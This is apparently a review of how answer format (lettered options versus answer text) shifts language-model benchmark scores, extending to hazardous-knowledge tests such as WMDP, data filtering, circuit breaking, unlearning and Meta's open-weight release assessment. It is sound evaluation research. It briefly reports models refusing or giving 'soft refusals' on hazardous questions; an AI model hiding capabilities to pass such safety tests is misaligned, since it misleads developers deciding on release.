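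| Model | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, cloze | MMLU, letter | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, letter | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 24.3 | 66.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 27.0 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
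| Llama 3 70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Pythia, Falcon and the first OLMo answer more than 70% of ARC-Easy science questions correctly in the cloze format, but score only about as well as guessing when they must choose an answer by its letter. A base model is trained to predict continuations, so it can show knowledge in the cloze format before it has learned to match answers to letters.

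Model size alone doesn't determine how much the answer format affects scores. The two OLMo models are the same size, but the later release scored 57 points higher on ARC-Easy by letter and only 3 points higher by cloze. Someone who saw only the letter scores would think the later release knew much more science. StableLM2 is less than a quarter of Falcon's size and scores much higher by letter, but Falcon scores higher by cloze.

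Gu and colleagues also followed the April 2024 OLMo through training. The model's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. The letter score later overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues used their colour-copying task to find when the same change happened in the July 2024 OLMo. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the model's accuracy at choosing the correct letter rose from near chance to near 100%, while it was still doing badly on harder tests. The prompt states the colour, so the improvement can't come from new knowledge about colours.

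Practice on exam-style questions can help models acquire this skill earlier. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) found that newer models had an unfair advantage on ARC and HellaSwag with MMLU-style lettered prompts, but found no sign of one with cloze prompts. Memorised test answers would probably have helped with both kinds of prompt, so practice with the format is a better explanation. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on the same research, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, reports that old and new models follow the same trend once results are adjusted for this practice. After the adjustment, MMLU accuracy starts to rise in much smaller models, so the apparently sudden emergence of MMLU ability may partly reflect models learning the format.

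Gu and colleagues' standard is to run both formats and keep the higher score. This adds a small upward bias because both scores are noisy. If both formats measured the same thing with independent errors of 1.5 points, the higher score would be about 0.8 points too high on average, far less than a 50-point format effect. A bigger drawback is that one model's reported score can come from the cloze format and another's from the letter format, which are different tasks.

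### Unfinished sentences and exam questions

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 open models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, half of them base models. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples, then the lead of letters over cloze in percentage points. The last column averages the paper's results for the individual models with five examples. PIQA questions are about how to do everyday physical tasks. PIQA and WinoGrande have two options per question, so chance accuracy is 50%.

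| Test | Letter | Cloze | Letter lead, no examples | Letter lead, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +26.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +5.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +30.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +10.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +18.4 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −4.1 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −0.2 |
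| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −7.4 |

Answering with a letter worked better on the five tests of exam-like questions and worse on the three where the model completes a text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better format depends on the kind of task. Completing a text resembles the model's training, while many exam questions call for comparing the options.

Results with worked examples suggest that unclear prompts caused many of the low letter scores. The lettered HellaSwag prompt listed the endings and stopped at "Completion:", with no instruction to choose one. Ten of the 22 models scored below 26%, including the 24-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Small, which scored 92.8% by letter on ARC-Challenge. A single example raised its HellaSwag score from 25.2% to 74.6%. Qwen3 8B Base rose from 29.2% to 84.5%, well above its cloze score of 76.4%. The number of models that scored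 higher on HellaSwag by letter than by cloze rose from one without examples to eight with five examples.

The cloze prompts had a similar fault, since they put each option directly after the question, without the word "Answer:". Adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen3 8B Base's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%.

The exception is OpenBookQA, where five examples didn't narrow the gap at all. Its right answers tend to be unusual strings, which is why Gu and colleagues recommend the mutual-information correction for it, as well as for CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Lee and colleagues corrected only for length, so part of the letter format's lead on these tests probably comes from cloze scoring penalizing unusual wording.

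Some of the rest comes from questions that need their options. One OpenBookQA question asks "Poison causes harm to which of the following?" and offers a tree, a robot, a house and a car. The tree is the obvious choice from that list, but a person or an animal is a more natural answer when no options are given. Lee and colleagues report accuracy only by benchmark, so the size of this effect is unknown.

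Answer length doesn't explain the pattern either. Cloze gave higher scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which have long options, but also on WinoGrande, which has short ones. The usual cloze version of WinoGrande puts each option into the gap and scores only the text that follows, which is the same for every option, so an option's length and wording don't directly affect the comparison.

Instruction tuning mainly raises scores when models answer by letter. With five examples, Llama 3.2 1B scored 46.0% on ARC-Easy by letter, and its instruction-tuned version scored 74.1%. With cloze scoring, the base model did slightly better, at 68.8% to 66.6%. Adding examples can also lower the letter score of a model this small. The base model scored 67.4% with no examples and 37.9% with ten.

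### Does choosing a format for each question measure knowledge?

Lee and colleagues then trained a small language model, DeBERTaV3, as a classifier to choose the better format, letters or cloze, for each question. They compared the results with those from the single format that worked best for the tested model on each benchmark.

The first classifier learned from the labels of human annotators, who chose cloze when an option would complete the question's text as a sentence and letters otherwise. Choosing formats this way lowered accuracy on nearly every test, by an average of 17.0 points on OpenBookQA and 7.9 on MMLU. Grammatical fit is a poor guide to which format gives higher accuracy, at least with these prompts.

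The second classifier learned from the tested model's own results on training questions. If only one format gave the right answer, that format became the label, provided it gave the right answer a higher probability. If both were right, the label was the format that gave the right answer the larger lead. The training set excluded questions that the model got wrong in both formats. This classifier raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It lowered accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 points and changed accuracy on the other tests by less than a point.

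They read the gains as knowledge that a fixed format had hidden. However, their description says that the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer", which would tell it where the right option is. Suppose a model answers A to every lettered question. The classifier can send all the questions whose answer is A to the letter format, where the model will be right, and send the rest to cloze. If $s$ is the share of questions with that answer and $c$ is the cloze accuracy, the combined accuracy is

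$$s + (1 - s)\,c$$

This assumes that cloze accuracy doesn't depend on the right answer's position among the options. For a model that always gives the same letter, $s$ is also its letter score. The table compares the formula with the reported results for models whose letter scores were close to chance.

| Model and test | Letter | Cloze | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
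| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Mistral Nemo Base, PIQA | 50.5 | 82.2 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The match is close enough that the gains could come almost entirely from the answer key.

The test on other models supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained another classifier on the majority vote of three models, then used it on all 22. The gains mostly carried over on HellaSwag and PIQA, but on WinoGrande 11 of the other 19 models lost accuracy, by up to 19.6 points. Qwen3 0.6B Base fell to 40.0%, although it scored at least 50% in both formats and chance is 50%. A classifier with no information about the answers seems unlikely to cause such a drop. It could happen if this model tends to choose the opposite letter from the three that supplied the labels, because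 the classifier would then use letters exactly when they were wrong.

Removing the answer's position might not be enough to fix the method. A classifier trained on thousands of benchmark questions could work out some answers itself and pass them on through its choice of format. If an evaluator counts a question as right when the model answers it correctly in either format, a model that guesses at random both times among four options will score about 44%. The study's fairest check is SocialIQA, a test of social situations that the classifier wasn't trained on. The average gain there was 0.07 points. It is much safer to choose one format for each benchmark, using a separate set of questions to make the choice.

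### Training on several formats

If format skill is separate from knowledge, training on formats should make a model's answers more consistent without teaching it the answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with the questions they had rewritten in four forms. Each form had three paraphrases, and a model had to get two of the three right to pass that form. No test question appeared in training in any form.

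They trained GLM4 9B on the same set of source questions in several ways. The table shows the percentage of test questions passed.

| Further training | At least one form | All four forms | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 26.6 |
| Every question in four forms | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 34.2 |
| A random 30% in four forms | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
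| The 30% with the most uneven results in four forms | 90.2 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 30.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 26.6 |

The model in the last row is the important control. It was trained on as many examples as the two 30% versions, with the same questions and correct answers, but only in multiple-choice format. Its multiple-choice score rose by more than 5 points, while its open-ended score didn't change. A developer could easily mistake such a gain for new knowledge.

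Liu and colleagues measure consistency by dividing the all-four figure by the at-least-one figure, to exclude questions the model can't answer. But guessing keeps many of them in. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass the true-or-false form on half the questions and the multiple-choice form on 16%, so it would pass at least one form on about 58%. A better comparison uses only the questions a model passes in fill-in-the-blank form, where guessing rarely works. Of the questions GLM4 9B passed in that form, it also passed 49% in the other three forms before training, and 60% after training on all four.

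The gain in open-ended answers could come from better recall or from learning the kind of short reply that graders accept. It carried over only weakly to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where open-ended accuracy rose from 23.4% to 24.6%. Larger models were more consistent before any extra training. Without it, GLM4 32B passed all four forms on 26.0% of the questions, a higher share than the 9B model reached with it.

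### Facts with one fixed name

Capitals and official languages have few synonyms, so they show how much format matters when wording has little effect. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 such facts through 105 stages of training of OLMo 3 7B, using six formats. The researchers expected that once the model could produce a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, the fact would appear in the second as well. It failed to appear in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test. Stricter and looser definitions of a known fact gave similar rates.

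Recognising a capital in a list takes less knowledge than naming it, and success in multiple choice was an especially poor sign of success in other formats. When the model had first recognised a fact in a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, it also answered correctly in a second format 3 to 42% of the time, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it had first produced in its own words, the range was 40 to 90%. These figures exclude pairs in which true-or-false was the second format.

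Written reasoning seems to reduce this dependence on format. Elhelo and colleagues switched off small sets of components in Gemma 2 9B that mattered for a particular fact in a particular format. On questions about which country a landmark is in, this lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for another format barely affected direct answers but lowered accuracy by 11 to 31% when the model reasoned first, so it apparently uses several sets of components to recall the same fact when it reasons. But a model needs to be trained to use written reasoning. On MMLU, Gu and colleagues found that prompts for step-by-step reasoning helped the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and slightly hurt the base version.

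### The likely direction of error

The next table combines the two axes. "Too low" and "too high" are relative to what the model could show without help from the options. A question mark means the studies described so far don't compare formats for that case.

| Model and scoring | Unfinished sentence | One fixed name or number | Many possible wordings | Needs the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or early base model, letters | Too low | Probably too low | Too low | ? |
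| Small or early base model, answer text | Slightly too high on HellaSwag | ? | Too low | Probably too low |
| Large or instruction-tuned model, letters | Too low without examples, unclear with them | Probably too high | Probably too high | ? |
| Reasoning model, written answers | ? | Too high on calculations | Too high | ? |

The HellaSwag entry and part of the "many wordings" column are based on paraphrase experiments by Janeiro and colleagues, in which scores changed by only 2 to 3 points. By comparison, the errors in the top row can reach 50 points.

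For commercial frontier models, the evidence is mostly about written answers. The models Gringras tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on MMLU without the options. Li and colleagues found that the letter of the right answer had little effect on GPT-5.2's performance in English but a large effect in Chinese. For models like these, an English multiple-choice score is more likely to overstate what the model can recall without options than to understate its knowledge because of the letters. In other languages, the letters can still distort scores considerably.

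## What does the format do to biosecurity and cybersecurity scores?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a widely used public test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure such knowledge in language models and to test methods of removing it. Its questions have four options, as MMLU's do, so the same format effects can raise or lower its scores. But a misleading WMDP score can affect whether a developer releases a model.

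### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues collected questions about closely related topics, such as earlier research that a dangerous project would build on. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from descriptions of how an attack might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

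Li and colleagues removed every question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers advised on US export controls. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one of the company's models, lists 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

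Removing the most sensitive questions could have made the public set a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge. To check, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions withheld from the public set. Accuracy was similar on both sets, before and after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that accuracy on the public questions reflects accuracy on the private ones. But both sets are multiple choice, so anything that inflates one score probably inflates the other.

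The original WMDP procedure uses letter scoring without worked examples. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, instead asks the model to write "ANSWER:" and a letter. Two published WMDP scores for the same model can therefore come from different methods.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They consider a high score inconclusive because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Errors in low scores are therefore especially important, since they could give false reassurance.

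### Where synonyms can matter

*Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) includes a harmless biology question about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The options are "pleural", "abdominal", "cranial" and "spinal". With letter scoring, a model gets the question right if it gives the most probability to the letter beside "cranial". Giving the word "skull" a higher probability than "cranial" doesn't lower its score, because the software doesn't measure the probability of either word.

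When questions are lettered, synonym competition can have very little effect on instruction-tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that synonyms could have changed at most about 4% of these models' choices on lettered MMLU questions with two worked examples. WMDP's prompt has no examples, so a small base model could still score about 25% whatever it knows, but this would be due to the lettered format rather than synonyms.

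The problem applies in full when the prompt leaves out the options. A model may give most of its probability to "the skull" or "the cranial cavity", but the software compares only the four listed words. The effect may be small in this example, since "spinal" and "abdominal" are equally abrupt answers and lose probability in the same way. But many other WMDP biology options are whole sentences. A model is very unlikely to produce any particular sentence word for word, so its score depends heavily on how the question writer phrased each option.

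### Picking the longest answer

Letter scoring has the opposite weakness, because the options can reveal the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. A score of 50% is therefore much weaker evidence of biology knowledge than the 25% chance level suggests.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the options without the question to find the questions whose options gave the strongest cues. Llama 3.3 70B was right 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 179 expected if their successes had been independent, so they seem to have relied on many of the same cues. The researchers dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust lettered test.

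The smaller set is fairer but probably also harder. Some options are true statements about biology, and a model that knows the biology can pick them out without seeing the question. Dropping every question that three models answered without seeing it therefore removes some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that can be answered by test-taking tricks. Part of the fall in scores comes from losing these easy questions.

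O'Brien and colleagues also made a test for answer-text scoring. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove 197 questions that don't work without their options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. They scored the remaining 1,076 with a correction for answer length.

The table shows percentage accuracy for the researchers' own model and six other open models. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the two formats on the 1,076 questions alone. It assumes that each model got all 197 excluded questions right by letter, which gives the smallest possible gap.

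| Model | Letters, all 1,273 | Letters, 868 | Answer text, 1,076 | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 17.8 |
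| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 | 19.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers at least 67% of the 1,076 questions correctly by letter, but only 46% by answer text. Someone who saw only the 46% score might conclude that the model knows little about the subject.

The format also changes comparisons between models. Gemma 3 4B scores 9 points higher than the unfiltered model on the 868 lettered questions, but the two are level on answer text. Llama scores 3 points higher than Tulu in one format and 3.5 points lower in the other, although differences that small could partly be noise.

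O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap comes from synonyms and how much from seeing the options. The best available guide is Janeiro and colleagues' work on grade-school science, where adding up several wordings of each option raised the two larger models' scores by 2 to 3 points. If biology were similar, synonyms would explain only a small part of a 20-point gap. But WMDP's options are longer and more technical, so the effect could be larger. Measuring it would require rewording every option, right and wrong, and rescoring the same 1,076 questions.

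### The better safeguard depends on the format

O'Brien and colleagues built these two tests to find out whether a model still lacks knowledge of dangerous biology after training if the relevant text is left out of its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model's data was unfiltered. For another, a strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biology words. A weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them.

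| Training data | Letters, 868 questions | Answer text, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 |

The strong filter seems to have removed everything the test can detect when models are scored by answer text. When they are scored by letter, it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, while the weak filter removed about half. The strong filter therefore looks better than the weak one only when models are scored by answer text, but each score has a sampling error of around 1.5 points, so the reversal may be noise.

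The results differ more clearly between formats for circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. It changes the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity, while ordinary text has its usual effect. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did on lettered questions, but filtering lowered them slightly more on answer text. A developer who tested only one format could therefore choose either method, depending on the format.

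Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They wrote 1,000 new biology questions and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Filtered models used the passage to do well, but circuit-broken models often failed. Circuit breaking thus seems to make models worse at using relevant text in the prompt, which would include a list of options. Filtered models can still read and compare the options, so they may be gaining points from cues in them. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

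The filtered models could also have had lower letter scores because the filter removed exam questions from their training data, giving them less practice. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two finished models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biology research filtered out. The unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at almost 10 points, so it probably reflects a difference in knowledge.

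One experiment shows how scores can change without any new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately wrong biology to a filtered model's training, expecting its scores to fall, but they often rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the tests. They had tried to remove one such cue from their own 1,000 questions by telling the model that wrote them to avoid making the right answer the longest.

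On all 1,273 questions, the filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2% when answering by letter. These scores are well above chance, but they are weak evidence of knowledge because always picking the longest option scores 46%. Still, nothing shows that the models were using length, and some of their right answers may have come from knowledge that filtering didn't remove.

### City names and paired questions

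Ivanov and Volkov changed the WMDP biology questions in ways that should not affect what a model knows. In one test, they added city names as extra wrong options, so the choices for the pituitary gland's body cavity included Delhi, Kyoto and Minsk. They shuffled the options so that a preference for certain positions would not explain the results.

Going from 4 options to 10 lowered the scores of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 9 to 13% of their original values. With 26 options the loss was 11 to 17%.

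Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop in scores. Suppose a model scores 80% with four options because it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With ten options, even if it guessed equally among all of them, its score would fall to 76%, a relative loss of 5%. The observed losses were about twice as large or more, so the longer list seems to have disrupted answers that the models would otherwise have got right.

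In the other test, Ivanov and Volkov asked two questions at once and required both answers in a single reply. The loss per question ranged from 1.2% for Mistral Large to 31.6% for GPT-4o mini. They also tried listing the 16 possible pairs of answers as options. With this format, Mistral Large's loss rose to 11.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 31.2% to 17.4%.

Further training on paired chemistry questions reduced the loss on the biology pairs but did not remove it. GPT-4o mini's loss fell from 31.6% to 23.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 8.5% to 5.3%. Showing four worked examples made no clear difference.

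Ivanov and Volkov wanted to make old tests hard enough to separate strong models again, so lower scores served their purpose. In a safety test, the same changes can understate the danger, because a model that knows the answers but loses track of two questions at once could still help someone who asks one at a time. Ivanov and Volkov tested models from 2024 without extended reasoning and expected reasoning models to cope better, so current models' scores may not fall by the same amount.

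### Naming a tool with and without a list

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name suitable software for biological design, such as a program for generating protein structures. They wrote 61 questions and asked each one with a list of 53 programs and again without the list. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, answered every question three times and could search the web.

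Thirty-two of the 61 questions asked only what a program does. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these with the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. The other 29 questions described a biological goal with some potential for harm. The models scored lower on these but again generally did better with the list.

This gap is much smaller than the one between letters and answer text on WMDP, and several features of the test help explain why. With 53 options, a blind guess is right about 2% of the time if one program is correct, so guessing adds little to the score. Programs have fixed names, so a right answer is easy to recognise without a list. The graders also accepted suitable programs that weren't among the 53, so the open-ended version had more possible right answers. Models could also use web search to look up what they couldn't recall.

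Hiding the options therefore doesn't always reveal a large weakness in strong models with search. But the questions tested here only required finding the name of a tool, and the result may not extend to questions that need an explanation or a laboratory procedure.

### Select all that apply

The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In its multiple-response format, several statements can be correct and the model has to select all of them, which makes guessing far less useful. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

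The format can also make a model with a lot of partial knowledge look weak. If a question is marked correct only when the model selects exactly the right statements, a model that judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, would score about 24%.

Meta used this test and several others to assess Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy for that model and three open models Meta chose for comparison. BioKnowledge Proxy is Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, with different questions in each of its two formats. BioLP-Bench asks open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, and another model grades the answers.

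| Model | WMDP biology | BioKnowledge, one answer | BioKnowledge, several answers | Virology test | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 71.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 71.1 | 35.2 | 25.7 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 76.5 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 25.0 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 69.5 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 17.7 |
| Human experts | – | – | – | 22.0 | – |

On Meta's own test, scores are 31 to 41 points lower when several answers can be right. The two formats use different questions, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. But the strict marking would probably produce a large drop even if the two sets were equally difficult.

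Code World Model scored 23.8% on the virology test, far below its 78.1% on WMDP but about level with human experts, who scored 22.0%. Without the expert score, a reader could easily take the model's low virology score as a sign of safety.

The harder formats also show differences between models that WMDP doesn't. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are 0.1 points apart on WMDP biology but 13 points apart on the virology test, more than sampling error would usually produce. Code World Model trails Qwen3-Coder by 5 points on WMDP but leads it by 5 on BioLP-Bench. That lead doesn't fit Meta's summary that Code World Model consistently performs at or below the level of the other models, although gpt-oss-120b remains well ahead of both.

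### From cyber quizzes to hacking tasks

There is much less evidence on how format affects cybersecurity scores. O'Brien and colleagues, Ivanov and Volkov, and Lee and colleagues all compared formats on biology questions, or on biology and general academic questions. None of them gave models the same cybersecurity questions with and without answer options.

WMDP's cyber questions suggest what such a comparison might find, because many require interpreting code or the contents of a network message, which is closer to calculation than to factual recall. A model that gets a wrong result could still pick the nearest option, as in Ran and colleagues' environmental-science problems. Synonyms should matter little when the answer is a number, but more when it describes what the code does. Both predictions are extrapolated from other subjects.

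A stronger reason for developers to look beyond the quiz is that knowing facts about hacking is different from being able to hack. Li and colleagues accept that their questions can miss dangers that appear only when a model carries out a whole task. Meta therefore also tested the same four models on practical problems and let each one run commands and programs.

Cybench contains 40 professional-level puzzles from past hacking competitions. In the Hack The Box tests, Meta had the models try to break into ten practice computers, with hints and help after each failed step. The last test has 12 private problems about exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

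| Model | WMDP cyber (%) | Cybench, solved of 40 | Hack The Box, average steps completed (%) | Private problems, solved of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |

The models answered 61 to 71% of the quiz questions correctly, yet none of them fully broke into any of the ten computers. Quiz scores alone would greatly overstate how well these models can attack a system. The ranking also changes, with Llama 4 Maverick first on the quiz and last on Cybench, and gpt-oss-120b the reverse. But Cybench has only 40 puzzles, so a difference of four is weak evidence about which model is better, and the ranking on the Hack The Box steps roughly matches the quiz ranking.

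Format also affects scores on practical tests. Meta counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass that test 52% of the time. This scoring suits attackers, who can keep trying, but the result isn't comparable with a score from a single attempt. Other test conditions could lower scores, because the models had only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta says that better tools might reveal abilities its tests missed, although it found that more time made almost no difference.

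### How refusals enter the count

WMDP's original scoring method uses answer letters and can't register a refusal. When models write out their answers, a refusal usually counts as wrong, as it did for Llama 2 7B on MMLU. A more cautious model can then appear to know less.

If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its reported score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,a$$

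Suppose a model refuses a quarter of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly. It scores 60%, the same as a model that answers everything and gets 40% wrong. If the first model also knows the answers to the questions it refused, it knows 85%. Readers can see this range only if refusals are reported separately from the overall score.

Refusals had little effect on Meta's WMDP results. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, so refusals could have lowered its chemistry score by at most 1.7 points. The other three models refused none. On Meta's private biology tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 3 to 4% of the questions. On Cybench, it sometimes described a general strategy instead of carrying it out. Meta calls these responses possible soft refusals, and they are much harder to count because they look like failed attempts.

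Refusals mattered far more in the RAND tests. Lee and colleagues counted both the models' own refusals and blocks by external safety filters as "denials". Denials were common in most of the closed models when a question described a risky goal, and they noticeably lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score even on questions without such a goal. Models also scored lower on the risky questions they did answer, so denials explain only part of the difference.

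A refusal is also weak evidence that a user can't get the information. Lee and colleagues saw one model refuse and then offer to help if the user described a harmless purpose. They point out that a user could leave out the context that triggered the refusal. A test that marks such a reply wrong measures how the safeguard responds to one wording of the request, and is a poor measure of what the model knows.

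### When a low score clears a model

Meta used its results to decide whether to release Code World Model with open weights, which let anyone download and change the model. Meta found that the model generally did no better than open models already available, rated the risk as moderate and released it. It based that decision on many tests, including WMDP, private biology questions and the hacking tasks.

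Code World Model scored 78% on WMDP biology, so Meta could not argue that the model lacks the knowledge the test covers. It had to show, by comparison with other models, that the release would add little to what people could already get elsewhere. A format effect that lowers every model's score equally doesn't hurt this argument, but one that lowers only Code World Model's score or raises only the other models' scores does.

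Meta took several steps to avoid understating the new model's abilities. It tried different system prompts (standing instructions placed before each conversation) and reported the best results, and it allowed very long replies so that models could finish reasoning. Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes wrote their multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used a language model to extract the answers before scoring. Without that step, formatting errors could have made the new model look safer than it was. Meta did not test what a malicious user could achieve by training the model further, which could raise its abilities above the reported scores.

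When developers use a test to rule out danger, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high. If the score is too high, the developer may delay a harmless model or pay for further tests. Li and colleagues suggest treating a high WMDP score as a trigger for closer examination by experts. If the score is too low, the developer may skip that examination and release a dangerous model. If the model's weights are open, the release can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

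If releasing a dangerous model would cost 50 times as much as a round of expert testing, and the testing would reliably catch the danger, then testing is worth its cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A low score justifies skipping the testing only if it brings that chance below 2%, and a low score from a format that often hides what a model knows can't do that.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong-filter model's answer-text score of 24.4% doesn't establish that the model knows nothing. The same scoring method gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only 46.3% on questions where it scored at least 67% by letter, so the method can miss much of what a model knows. The filtered model scored 35.4% by letter. Cues may have inflated that score, but it is the safer starting point for deciding whether to release the model.

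## Why does the format matter when hazardous knowledge has been removed?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specific knowledge. It takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but it is hard to verify because developers have to show that the knowledge is absent. They usually cite a low multiple-choice score as evidence.

### How researchers judge unlearning

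Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set $D_f$ covers the hazardous subject and the retain set $D_r$ is harmless. Further training then minimises

$$L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first term rewards forgetting, the second rewards unchanged behaviour on harmless text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Two methods appear in nearly every comparison. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text by pushing it toward a random vector. Its forget loss is $\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$, where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activity at a middle layer, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the size of the target vector. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead works on the model's output, with a loss that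 falls as the model gives the text to be forgotten a lower probability than the original model did.

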